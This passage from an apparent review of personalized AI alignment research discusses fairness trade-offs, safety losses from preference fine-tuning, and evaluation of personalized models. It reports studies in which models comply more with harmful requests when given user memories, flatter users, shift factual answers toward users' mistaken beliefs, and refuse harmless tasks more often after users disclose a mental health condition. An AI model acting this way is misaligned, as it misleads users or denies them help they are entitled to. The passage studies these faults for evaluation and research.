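Another approach is to accept only Pareto improvements, meaning changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Moving from the pooled model to Personalized RM is a Pareto improvement for the eight users, because seven gain and user 5 stays at 0.86. A strict Pareto rule would block moving from the pooled model to separate models, even though that doubles user 8's accuracy, because user 2 loses 2 points and user 3 loses 5.

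The rule also doesn't specify who should gain. A developer could improve the pooled model for seven users, leave user 8 at 0.35, and call the result a Pareto improvement. *PAFO* uses the term "Pareto fairness" for a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, but such a state can be very unequal. Evaluators can use the Pareto rule to check that a method hasn't made anyone worse off, but they still need the lowest score to see whether it has helped the users who were doing worst.

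All of these rules assume that the scores measure how well off people are. Parfit states this assumption for his own examples, where each extra unit gives about the same benefit to whoever receives it. Ranking accuracy doesn't meet that condition, since Rezk and colleagues found that higher accuracy often didn't lead to better responses. The rules would be more meaningful if they were applied to each user's own ratings of the text they receive.

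### Training for both groups

*PAFO* tries to improve accuracy for minority users without reducing it for the majority. Its starting point is that ordinary training adds up the penalty over all preference pairs, so common preferences influence the model more than rare ones. This remains true when the model is given the identity of the user who made each choice.

The method has three steps:

1. Train a personalized reward model on everyone's preferences. It receives a learned embedding for each user and some of that user's past choices.
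2. Make a copy for each minority group and train it further on that group's preferences alone. These copies are the minority specialists, and the original model serves as the specialist for the majority.
3. Train a single final model to imitate the right specialist for each user. If the specialist scores one response 2 points above the other, the final model's target is a probability of 0.88 that the user prefers it. The training penalty also includes the ordinary one for the user's recorded choices.

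During training, the developer has to know which group each user belongs to, but not when the model is in use. This matters because the developer won't know in advance whether a new user's tastes are unusual.

The researchers tested PAFO on two synthetic datasets. They created 100 users from Personal-LLM, each with 20 preference pairs for training and 20 for testing, and treated the 15 with the lowest support rates as the minority. They drew the users' weights so that nearly all of each user's preferences came from one of ten reward models, which makes these users closer to ten types of person than to 100 individuals.

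The second dataset, DSP, has answers to each prompt in five styles. Of its 500 simulated users, 60% prefer an academic style and 25% a business style. The remaining 15% are the minority users, divided equally among those who prefer entertainment, literary and ordinary answers. When a prompt asks for three things a job hunter needs, for example, the literary users prefer a reply in rhyme. Each pair of answers contains one in the user's favourite style and one in a style chosen at random from the other four. A model that always ranked academic answers first and business answers second, and chose at random among the rest, would be right about minority users only 25% of the time.

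The table shows accuracy as a percentage. Dong and colleagues call P-RLHF "Personalized RM". The reweighted version counts minority users' pairs more heavily during training, and the regularized version adds a penalty for differences between users.

| | Personal-LLM: minority | Majority | Slope | DSP: minority | Majority | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 0.77 | 31.5 | 78.8 | 0.68 |
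| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 0.74 | 30.9 | 77.2 | 0.66 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 0.80 | 33.7 | 78.2 | 0.64 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 0.52 | 69.7 | 78.4 | 0.24 |
| P-RLHF, regularized | 71.3 | 90.1 | 0.46 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 0.25 |
| P-RLHF, reweighted | 73.3 | 90.1 | 0.47 | 72.7 | 76.4 | 0.17 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 0.42 | 74.5 | 78.7 | 0.17 |

On both datasets, PAFO has the highest minority accuracy and a higher majority accuracy than P-RLHF. Compared with the pooled model, it raises minority accuracy by 18 points on Personal-LLM and 43 on DSP, but most of that improvement comes from P-RLHF. PAFO itself adds about 5 points on each dataset.

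The specialists are important to this result. When the final model imitated the general model for every user instead, minority accuracy was only 1 point above P-RLHF's on Personal-LLM and no higher on DSP. Minority accuracy could still improve. A specialist trained further on minority users alone reached 86.7% for that group on Personal-LLM and 82.7% on DSP, although its accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5% and 49.4%. PAFO achieves roughly a third of that minority gain and avoids the loss to the majority.

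*PAFO* argues that simpler fixes help the minority but hurt the majority. Reweighting did lower the majority's score by 2 points on DSP, but on Personal-LLM, reweighting and regularization both improved on P-RLHF for both groups. PAFO's lead over reweighting for the minority there amounts to five of 300 test pairs. The researchers limited the extra weight on minority pairs to between 10% and 30%, and chose the setting that was best for the majority as long as fairness improved. Heavier weights might have helped the minority more, though how much they would have hurt the majority is unknown.

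These are also group averages, so they can't show that every person gained. Some minority users may be worse off under PAFO even though the group's accuracy rose, and on DSP the minority combines three groups with different tastes. Separate scores for each of the three would be a better test of the Pareto claim.

Measuring only inequality can hide differences in accuracy. VPL has a lower slope than the pooled model on both datasets, which suggests that it is fairer, but it is less accurate for both the minority and the majority. On DSP, PAFO and reweighting have almost the same slope, although PAFO is about 2 points more accurate for both groups.

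### Why the two studies disagree about GPO

GPO has the lowest minority accuracy of any method on Personal-LLM in this comparison, but in Dong and colleagues' study it was the best method for user 8. Minority size doesn't explain the difference, because user 8 is one of eight users (12.5%) and the minority in *PAFO* is a similar 15%.

A more likely cause is the amount of training. GPO must learn to infer preferences from examples, which probably takes a lot of training. *PAFO* used only 20 training pairs per user and one or two passes through the data. Dong and colleagues' study used more than a thousand pairs per user, if its per-user scores come from the run with 10,000 samples.

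With little training, GPO seems to have learned what most users prefer and predicted it for everyone. On Personal-LLM, it is slightly more accurate than the pooled model for the majority but 23 points less accurate for the minority. On DSP, its accuracy is within 3 points of the pooled model's for both groups.

This explanation is untested, and GPO was also unreliable in Dong and colleagues' study. It failed for users 2 and 7, perhaps because it confused their preferences with another user's. Training GPO on the same users with 20, 200 and 2,000 pairs each would show whether the amount of data is responsible. Until someone does this, neither result is a good basis for general claims about how GPO treats minorities.

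### Answers that change with the user's identity

A model can predict everyone's preferences equally well and still give some people worse answers because of who they are. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about a user affects how well a model understands other people's emotions. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model has to say what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, regardless of who the user is.

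The researchers gave 15 models 33 questions of this kind. They compared results without a user profile, with profiles of wealthy and well-connected users, and with versions of the same profiles in which the user faced poverty or other barriers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% with no profile, 80% with the advantaged profiles and 77% with the disadvantaged ones, so most of the drop came from adding any profile. Seven models had a significant gap between the two kinds of profile. Six of them did better for advantaged users, by 1 to 5 points, but Qwen2.5 7B did 7 points better for disadvantaged users.

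The results of such audits depend heavily on how the model learns who the user is. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary or legal advice. They signalled race and gender through names, earlier conversations or explicit statements, and race also through dialect. For both race and gender, at least two cues gave clearly different results that favoured opposite groups in eight of nine combinations of model and topic. Results from a single cue favoured a different group from most of the other cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

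One reason is that a cue conveys more than the user's identity. OLMo2 7B never guessed that users writing in African American Vernacular English were Black, but it still answered them differently, probably because of the wording. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found similar inconsistency across seven models. Groups differed significantly in 20 of 24 comparisons when users stated their identity in the message, in 9 when the model saw real earlier conversations, and in 1 when the system prompt contained only a name. People who mention their age or gender may want the model to take it into account, so tests with explicit statements probably exaggerate the differences in ordinary use. Both studies recommend using several cues, and Tonneau and colleagues advise reporting the result for each.

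Even a reliable difference isn't always unfair. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea can be symptoms of a heart attack in many women, so giving everyone the same advice could serve them worse. A suggested salary, by contrast, should not change with the user's race when the job, city, education and experience are the same.

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a procedure. A language model checks whether removing a detail about the user would change the information needed to answer. If it wouldn't, the system answers without the detail and may then adjust the tone or level of explanation. On a test of factual questions, this reduced the variation in accuracy across 18 identities by an average of 77%.

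A different answer is good personalization when a fact about the user changes what is correct or useful, or when the user has asked for a different style. It is worse service when the model makes more mistakes, leaves out something useful or offers less for reasons unrelated to the question. Tone is harder to classify because it can change how people act on advice. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026), a small audit with 30 career questions, found that GPT-4 never refused anyone but used words such as "might" and "could" more often with younger men than with older US-born women. The study compared many pairs of groups without correcting for the number of tests, so this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, some users get more tentative advice than others without asking for it.

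## Loss of safety and general ability

Fitting a model to one person's tastes can make it worse at things every user needs, such as refusing dangerous requests or getting a calculation right. Dong and colleagues call this loss the personalization tax. To measure it, they took an existing reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on preference data, and tested it on RewardBench before and after:

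tax = accuracy before fine-tuning − accuracy after fine-tuning

### What RewardBench asks

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, collected 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the reward model's ranking accuracy on these pairs. The benchmark has four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly compares a strong model's answer to an everyday request with a weak model's answer.
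- Chat Hard (456 pairs) has trick questions and answers that look good but respond to a slightly different request.
- Safety (740 pairs) compares refusals with answers.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) compares correct maths solutions and computer code with versions that contain mistakes.

The safety section has 490 pairs in which the model should refuse the prompt and 250 in which it should answer because the prompt only sounds dangerous, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 66%, and one that always preferred answers would score 34%. A fall in the safety score can therefore mean that the model has become too permissive, too cautious, or less accurate overall.

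### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Dong and colleagues report RewardBench results for the pooled model, separate models for each user, and the conditional model, which receives the user's ID.

| | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| P-SOUPS: pooled | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| P-SOUPS: separate | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
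| P-SOUPS: conditional | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Personal-LLM: pooled | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Personal-LLM: separate | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Personal-LLM: conditional | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| TL;DR: pooled | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| TL;DR: separate | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| TL;DR: conditional | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.61 |

The losses are largest on P-SOUPS and smallest on TL;DR, where the separate models lost nothing at all.

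According to the study's abstract, personalization can introduce "up to 20% safety misalignment", but no safety score in the table fell by exactly 20 points. On P-SOUPS, the separate models lost 10 points on safety, 7 on reasoning and 20 on chat, so the 20% figure matches their loss in chat. The largest safety loss was 22 points, for the pooled and conditional models. The conditional model is nominally personalized, but it predicted users' choices on P-SOUPS no better than chance, and the pooled model lost just as much safety without any information about who the users were.

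In their summary of the methods, Dong and colleagues also mark VPL, GPO and Personalized RM as failing to avoid the tax. The appendix has no RewardBench scores for these three, so the size of their losses is unknown.

### The pooled model lost more

The separate models did better than the pooled model in all twelve comparisons, which cover four sections on three datasets. On safety, they led by 12 points on P-SOUPS, 5 on Personal-LLM and 6 on TL;DR. If personalization had caused the damage, the separate models should have lost more than the pooled model. These results show damage from fine-tuning on preference data, so "personalization tax" is a misleading name for it.

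They don't prove that personalization protects safety either, because the pooled and separate models differed in several ways. For example, the pooled model had to learn from contradictory labels. Suppose the original model scores response A 3 points above response B, but half the users prefer A and half prefer B. The training penalty is 0.05 for each user who chose A and 3.05 for each user who chose B, an average of 1.55. If the scores were equal, the average would be 0.69. Training therefore shrinks the gap, and it may also shrink the gaps between good and bad responses on RewardBench until small errors can reverse their order. This would explain why the pooled model lost most on P-SOUPS, where users' preferences conflict by design.

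The models may also have trained for different lengths of time. If the researchers divided the same data among the users, each separate model for P-SOUPS learned from about a sixth as many pairs as the pooled model, so it had less opportunity to drift. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, also matters. *DataRx* (2026) found that it affects how much safety is lost in fine-tuning on ordinary tasks.

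The separate models also lost safety on P-SOUPS, probably because the preferences they learned from concern style and length and don't reward refusals. Contradictory labels can't explain this loss, since each model learned from one consistent set of preferences. A model trained for someone who wants exhaustive answers might learn to score a long harmful answer above a two-line refusal. If so, safety should fall further for that user than for one who wants concise answers. Dong and colleagues could check this with the models they already have, but they report only one score for all users combined.

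Some of the differences may be due to chance. On TL;DR, the conditional model kept its safety score while the pooled model lost 5 points, although both were trained on the same choices and differed only in the ID. A single training run for each method can't show how much such scores vary from run to run.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's safety when the data has nothing to do with preferences. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models on harmless material such as school maths and science questions, and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts after each pass through the data. Harmful responses generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, one 4-billion-parameter model was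 safer, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. The study's conclusion would therefore have depended on whether it tested the models after one pass or five.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why harmless data can have this effect. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response, and another is that it depends on a small part of the model's weights. In either case, a modest change made for another purpose could undo the safety training.

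### A control that would separate the causes

To find out how much of the loss comes from personalization, researchers could start from the same reward model and train it in five ways:

| Run | Preference pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | n pairs | One user's choices |
| Common | The same n pairs | One standard for everyone, such as general quality |
| Mixed | The same n pairs | For each pair, the choice of a randomly drawn user |
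| Large mixed | Many times n pairs | For each pair, the choice of a randomly drawn user |
| Personal with safety | The same n pairs, plus safety pairs | One user's choices, plus the correct safety labels |

The difference between the personal and common runs is the true personalization tax, because both use consistent labels on the same pairs. Comparing the mixed run with the common run measures the effect of contradictory labels, and comparing the two mixed runs measures the effect of more training. The last run shows how much of the loss comes from missing safety examples. Each run needs several repetitions with different random seeds and a range of users. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend choosing training settings by how well the model learns its intended task, so that the comparison doesn't depend on arbitrary choices.

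### From safety scores to written answers

A reward model's score on safety pairs isn't enough to show how safe a system's answers are, just as its accuracy on preferences isn't enough to show how well they suit the user. Suppose a language model refuses a certain dangerous request 99% of the time and gives a harmful answer the other 1%. If the system generates one response, the user gets a harmful answer 1% of the time. If it generates 16 and returns the one the reward model scores highest, the rate rises to about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶) when the reward model always scores harmful answers above refusals. The rate falls to practically zero when the reward model always scores refusals higher. If the language model never writes a harmful answer, the reward model's ranking makes no difference to safety on this request.

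Training a language model on the scores makes the outcome even harder to predict, because the model can learn to write answers it used to avoid. Dong and colleagues tested only reward models, so their results are a reason to test personalized systems for safety but can't show that these systems give unsafe answers.

Kirk and colleagues trained both pooled and personalized language models, but the study's main results don't include a test with dangerous requests. Running a standard set of such requests through both models would take little work and allow a direct comparison of their safety.

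### Dangerous requests from a familiar user

The evidence is more direct for systems that personalize by putting information about the user in the prompt. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five language models harmful requests, with and without harmless memories of a user's earlier conversations about things like hobbies, work and plans. Five memory systems each retrieved three memories per request. The table shows how often an automated judge classified the response as harmful.

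| | Without memories (%) | With memories, range across systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8–29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5–29.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9–24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4–30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0–22.2 |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations. Guo and colleagues attribute this to intent legitimation, in which a harmless fact about the user makes a harmful request look reasonable. In their example, the system treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires because the user likes hiking.

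A longer prompt might also weaken a model's safety whatever it contains, so the researchers varied the subject of the memories. They added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, and kept the harmful requests the same. Harmful responses increased mainly in the categories related to that theme and stayed level or fell in the others, which is good evidence that the content of the memories matters. The effect also varied between users when the requests were worded as each person might put them. It was largest for a user who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support.

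Personal information can also make a model more cautious. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) found that models that carry out tasks usually refused more harmful tasks when given a short biography of the user, especially one that disclosed a mental health condition. Several models also refused more harmless tasks, so some people would get less help after disclosing a condition. The two studies' results may differ because Guo and colleagues' systems retrieved memories related to each request, while a general biography gives no particular reason to comply. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. An evaluation needs both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses more of everything would look safer if tested only on harmful ones.

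### Losses in reasoning

User profiles can also lower accuracy on questions whose answers don't depend on the user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from three standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge as conversational requests. Adding a profile to the prompt reduced accuracy by up to 4.3%.

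*PrefDisco* (2025) found a loss of similar size when models had to adapt their explanations to a user. Average accuracy was 65.2% with no preferences to follow, 61.8% when the model was told the user's preferences, and 60.1% when it had to discover them by asking questions. Accuracy fell in maths and science but rose in social reasoning. A preference can require different reasoning, such as a solution without advanced calculus for a beginner, and the model may be worse at it.

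*PrefDisco* goes too far in concluding that personalization has "fundamental cognitive costs". Solving a problem without calculus is harder whether the instruction to avoid it comes from a user's profile or from an exam paper. To isolate the effect of personalization, researchers would have to give the same instruction without attributing it to a user.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) include a similar control in *DRIFTLENS*. They sorted the steps of models' written reasoning by the values each step appealed to, and measured how much the pattern changed when the prompt included a fact such as the user's age or occupation. They compared this with the change caused by additions with no real content. Facts about the user caused medium to large changes beyond that level in all four models. The questions had no single correct answer, so this shows that the reasoning changed but not whether it got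 worse.

### Answers that are safe for one user and harmful for another

RewardBench has one correct choice in each pair for every user, but a fasting plan that is safe for most adults could be dangerous for someone with a history of eating disorders. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group of users. A model has user-specific safety if it recognizes such a risk and refuses to give that response.

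Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, studied this problem with health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. A model judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5 ("safe"). With profiles, the same answers averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability.

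The researchers then added personal details to the questions to see whether users could get safer answers by explaining their situation. They used up to five details, choosing either those users said they would mention or those professionals considered important. Neither way of choosing them fully closed the gap.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers did not systematically check the judge against human experts. A judge given a profile that mentions debts and illnesses might give lower scores to any advice for that person. Testing profiles of equally vulnerable people whose problems are unrelated to the question would show how much of the gap comes from this bias.

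These results complicate the idea of a personalization tax, since a model that ignores the user's situation can be less safe than one that considers it. But a model often won't have the information it needs about the user, so *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tests whether its response reflects that important information is missing. The model receives a harmless-looking image and question, while the evaluators also see a user profile that makes the obvious answer risky.

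People also disagree about what counts as harmful. *PluriHarms* (2026) asked US annotators to judge how harmful prompts were, and predicted their judgements more accurately with personalized methods than with a single consensus. Some departures from a standard safety label may therefore reflect a real difference in values. Such a difference can't justify the losses on P-SOUPS, because its users differ about style, length and difficulty but didn't ask for a different standard of safety.

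### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, but the results are inconsistent. *DataRx* found that the benefit of randomly chosen examples varied widely. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studied models that learned behaviour appropriate in research and then wrongly applied it to private information. Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original training examples four to one.

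Too many safety examples can also make a model reject harmless requests, as *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) examined the reverse problem of adding safety to a capable model. When the researchers updated all the model's weights, training only on safety data badly damaged its general performance, and mixing in general data reduced the gain in safety. They got the best balance by training a small set of added weights on refusals alone.

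The choice of examples may matter more than their number. Developers rarely publish the data they used to make a model safe, so *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes having the model answer safety prompts before fine-tuning, then mixing those answers into the fine-tuning data. All these studies concern ordinary fine-tuning, and how much the added data would reduce a model's accuracy on individual preferences is still unknown.

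A different approach is to keep one safety rule for everyone and personalize only within it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) gives a formal version, in which every user's reward includes the same large penalty K for an unsafe action:

reward for user u = personal reward − K if the action is unsafe

If personal rewards never differ by more than 3 points and K is 10, no user's taste can make an unsafe action the best choice. The method tries to learn this rule from what all users consistently avoid. It can't do so from data like P-SOUPS if no pair contains an unsafe response. It would also miss an answer that endangers only a few people, because most users have no reason to avoid it. *SafeCRS* (2026) addresses such cases in recommendation systems by training the system to follow each user's safety limits. For example, a horror film may be fine for most people but not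 for someone with a history of trauma.

For systems that use memories, Guo and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no training. The system looks for memories that might make a request seem legitimate, then adds a reminder not to use personal information to justify anything unsafe. They measured the cost with questions about past conversations, scoring the answers by their overlap with correct ones (F1). These are the results with GPT-4o-mini, which gave harmful responses 23.1% of the time without memories:

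| Memory system | Harmful responses (%) | F1 on questions about the user |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7 → 19.6 | 44.2 → 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5 → 19.4 | 34.7 → 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7 → 24.1 | 30.0 → 24.4 |

The reminder barely lowered the system's score on questions about the user with MemOS and MemU, but lowered it by nearly a fifth with A-Mem. With MemOS and MemU, the rate of harmful responses also fell below that of the model without memories, so the reminder must do more than cancel the effect of the memories. It probably makes the model more cautious in general. Giving the same reminder to the model without memories, and testing both versions on harmless requests, would show whether the extra safety comes with needless refusals.

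## Flattery, misused personal details and distorted answers

Tests like RewardBench give the model no information about the user, so they can't reveal faults that appear only when it has some. Three such faults are especially relevant to personalized alignment. Sycophancy, which also appeared in PRISM-X, is excessive agreement and flattery. Over-personalization is the use of personal details where they don't belong. Factual distortion occurs when the answer to a factual question shifts towards the user's beliefs or profile.

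Each fault resembles something that a good personalized assistant should do, as these invented examples show:

| Fault | What the model knows, and the question | Properly adapted answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user values honesty. "I told my flatmate in front of guests that her cooking was awful. Was I wrong?" | "You could have been just as honest in private. Saying it in front of guests was unkind, so I'd apologize." | "Not at all. You were honest, and that takes courage." |
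| Over-personalization | The user has a Mac and plays chess. "How do I add a printer?" | The steps for a Mac | The steps for a Mac, each compared to a chess opening |
| Factual distortion | The user believes that antibiotics cured their last cold. "Will antibiotics help with this one?" | "No. Your last cold probably cleared up by itself. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics only work on bacteria." | "Yes, they should help you recover faster, as they did last time." |

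All six answers use what the model knows about the user. The fact that a user values honesty is a good reason to discuss it, but it doesn't make the remark any kinder. The right steps for adding a printer depend on whether the user owns a Mac, not on whether they play chess.

Sycophancy and factual distortion overlap, and many researchers call both sycophancy. But an answer can become wrong without any flattery, for example because the model shortens its reasoning for someone who likes brief answers.

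### The same question with and without user information

The basic test asks a model the same question with and without information about the user, and checks both answers against a correct answer that doesn't depend on the user. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, call their main measure the breakage rate:

breakage rate = of the questions a model gets right without user information, the share it gets wrong with it

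Comparing overall accuracy can hide this damage. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a profile. With a profile, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong but answers 10 others correctly. Accuracy is still 80%, but the breakage rate is 12.5% (10 of 80).

Some answers also change by chance, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 repeatedly with no user information. About 2% of its correct answers to science questions and 1% of those to moral questions became wrong from one run to another. Researchers should subtract this chance rate from the breakage rate, which Okite and colleagues' measure doesn't do.

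The test also needs questions whose answers should depend on the user, because a model that ignores the user easily passes the questions whose answers should not. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini questions unrelated to anything it knew about the user, and scored how well it avoided bringing up personal details. The model scored highest with no memory, at 99.9 out of 100, and between 38 and 78 with four different memory systems.

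Hu and colleagues therefore also used LoCoMo, a test of recalling facts from long conversations. MemOS, one of the four memory systems, answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% for simple retrieval of past messages. On OP-Bench as a whole, simple retrieval scored higher, with 56 to MemOS's 42. A developer who used only one of these tests would therefore choose a different system depending on the test.

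### Sycophancy with real users' histories

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested sycophancy with information from real people. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the person to be in the wrong in all ten cases. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

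Each model answered without user information, with a student's full conversations in the prompt, and with a memory profile summarizing what those conversations revealed about the student.

| | Sycophantic without user information (%) | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
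| GPT-5.1 | 41 | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |

The changes are regression estimates for students who were neither men nor liberals, though gender and politics made no significant difference. GPT-4o judged the responses and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample. The figures for Llama 4 Scout are less reliable than the others because the researchers had to drop the 38% of students' conversation histories that made the model write nonsense.

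The largest increases come from memory profiles, but the prompt accompanying them also told the model to personalize its answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Giving the model the same instruction with a stranger's profile would separate the two effects.

Long prompts can also increase sycophancy regardless of their content. For each student, the researchers assembled unrelated conversations that were as long as the student's history but contained no details about the student. These raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Prompt length could therefore explain all of the small effect that real conversations had on GPT-4.1 Mini and most of their effect on Gemini. A fair comparison needs both a version with no added text and one with irrelevant text of the same length.

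GPT-5.1 shows that a model can have a user's information without becoming more sycophantic. Even without that information, though, it failed to suggest any fault in 41% of its answers. A small change in sycophancy therefore doesn't mean the rate is low, and an evaluation should report both the rate without user information and the change when it is added.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

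The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Users' approval was a poor safeguard because flattery can raise it, as it raised participants' ratings in PRISM-X.

The update changed the model for everyone, so it is mainly evidence about training on user feedback. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but says "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' results, where the effect of a memory profile ranged from zero to 45 points depending on the model.

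### Personal details in the wrong place

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models. Each model received between 4 and 16 facts about an invented user in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In 200 cases, the question concerned one part of the user's life and facts about other parts were irrelevant. Another 100 questions required the model to use the facts.

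A model judge scored how badly each response misused personal details, and the tested model failed a question if any of its three responses scored 3 or more out of 5. The table also shows the failure rate for a single response.

| | Misused details, one response (%) | Misused details, any of three (%) | Failed to use relevant details properly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 4 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 13 | 53 |
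| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5 | 59.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 76 | 91 | 12 |
| Median of all 18 models | 28 | 53 | 16.5 |

The study's headline figure is a median of 53%, but the median for a single response is 28%. Neither figure shows how often the fault occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of facts and questions that made models fail and kept the most effective ones. The judge was also somewhat strict. Of 52 responses checked, it flagged 25 and a human annotator flagged 20. Both flagged 17 of the same responses.

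To test whether the facts caused the failures, Pulipaka and colleagues took 50 questions from each test of misuse and gave the models facts about a different invented user. For misplaced details, the range of failure rates across models fell from 4–60% to 2–20%. This is good evidence that the content of the facts matters, but the search had matched each question with facts likely to cause trouble, so randomly chosen facts would do less harm anyway.

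The table's other columns should be read in light of the last one. GPT-4o rarely misuses personal details, but it failed to use them fully in more than half the cases where it should have. Claude Opus 4.5 misuses them at a similar rate and almost always uses relevant ones properly, so it is much better at telling when to use personal details and when not to.

Filtering out facts before they reach the model has the same trade-off. When the system passed on only facts with at least 60% similarity to the question, misuse fell from 50% to 0% on average, but failures to use relevant facts rose from 20% to 97% because the filter removed nearly everything. Using a language model to choose which facts to pass on worked better, reducing misuse from 50% to 31% while failures to use relevant facts rose from 19% to 27%.

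Google reports that its Gemini assistant, which can draw on a user's email, photos and other data, can rely too heavily on one personal detail. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) calls this "tunnel vision". If someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia, Gemini may plan the whole trip around coffee shops. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns of a different error, in which Gemini may infer from hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course that they love golf, when they only go because their son plays. The user can correct this false belief by saying so, but the belief about coffee shops is true, so the model has to identify when it is relevant.

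### Factual answers that follow the user's beliefs

Bensal and colleagues tested whether a user's mistaken beliefs carry over into a model's later answers. They used 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas for which people had strongly agreed on the right choice. For each question, language models wrote a conversation in which a user expressed a belief that favoured a particular wrong answer. The tested model later answered the question with no history, with the whole conversation in its prompt, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from the conversation.

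The table shows how many of GPT-5.2's correct answers changed to the wrong answer the user's belief favoured.

| | Science and medicine (%) | Moral dilemmas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Whole conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |

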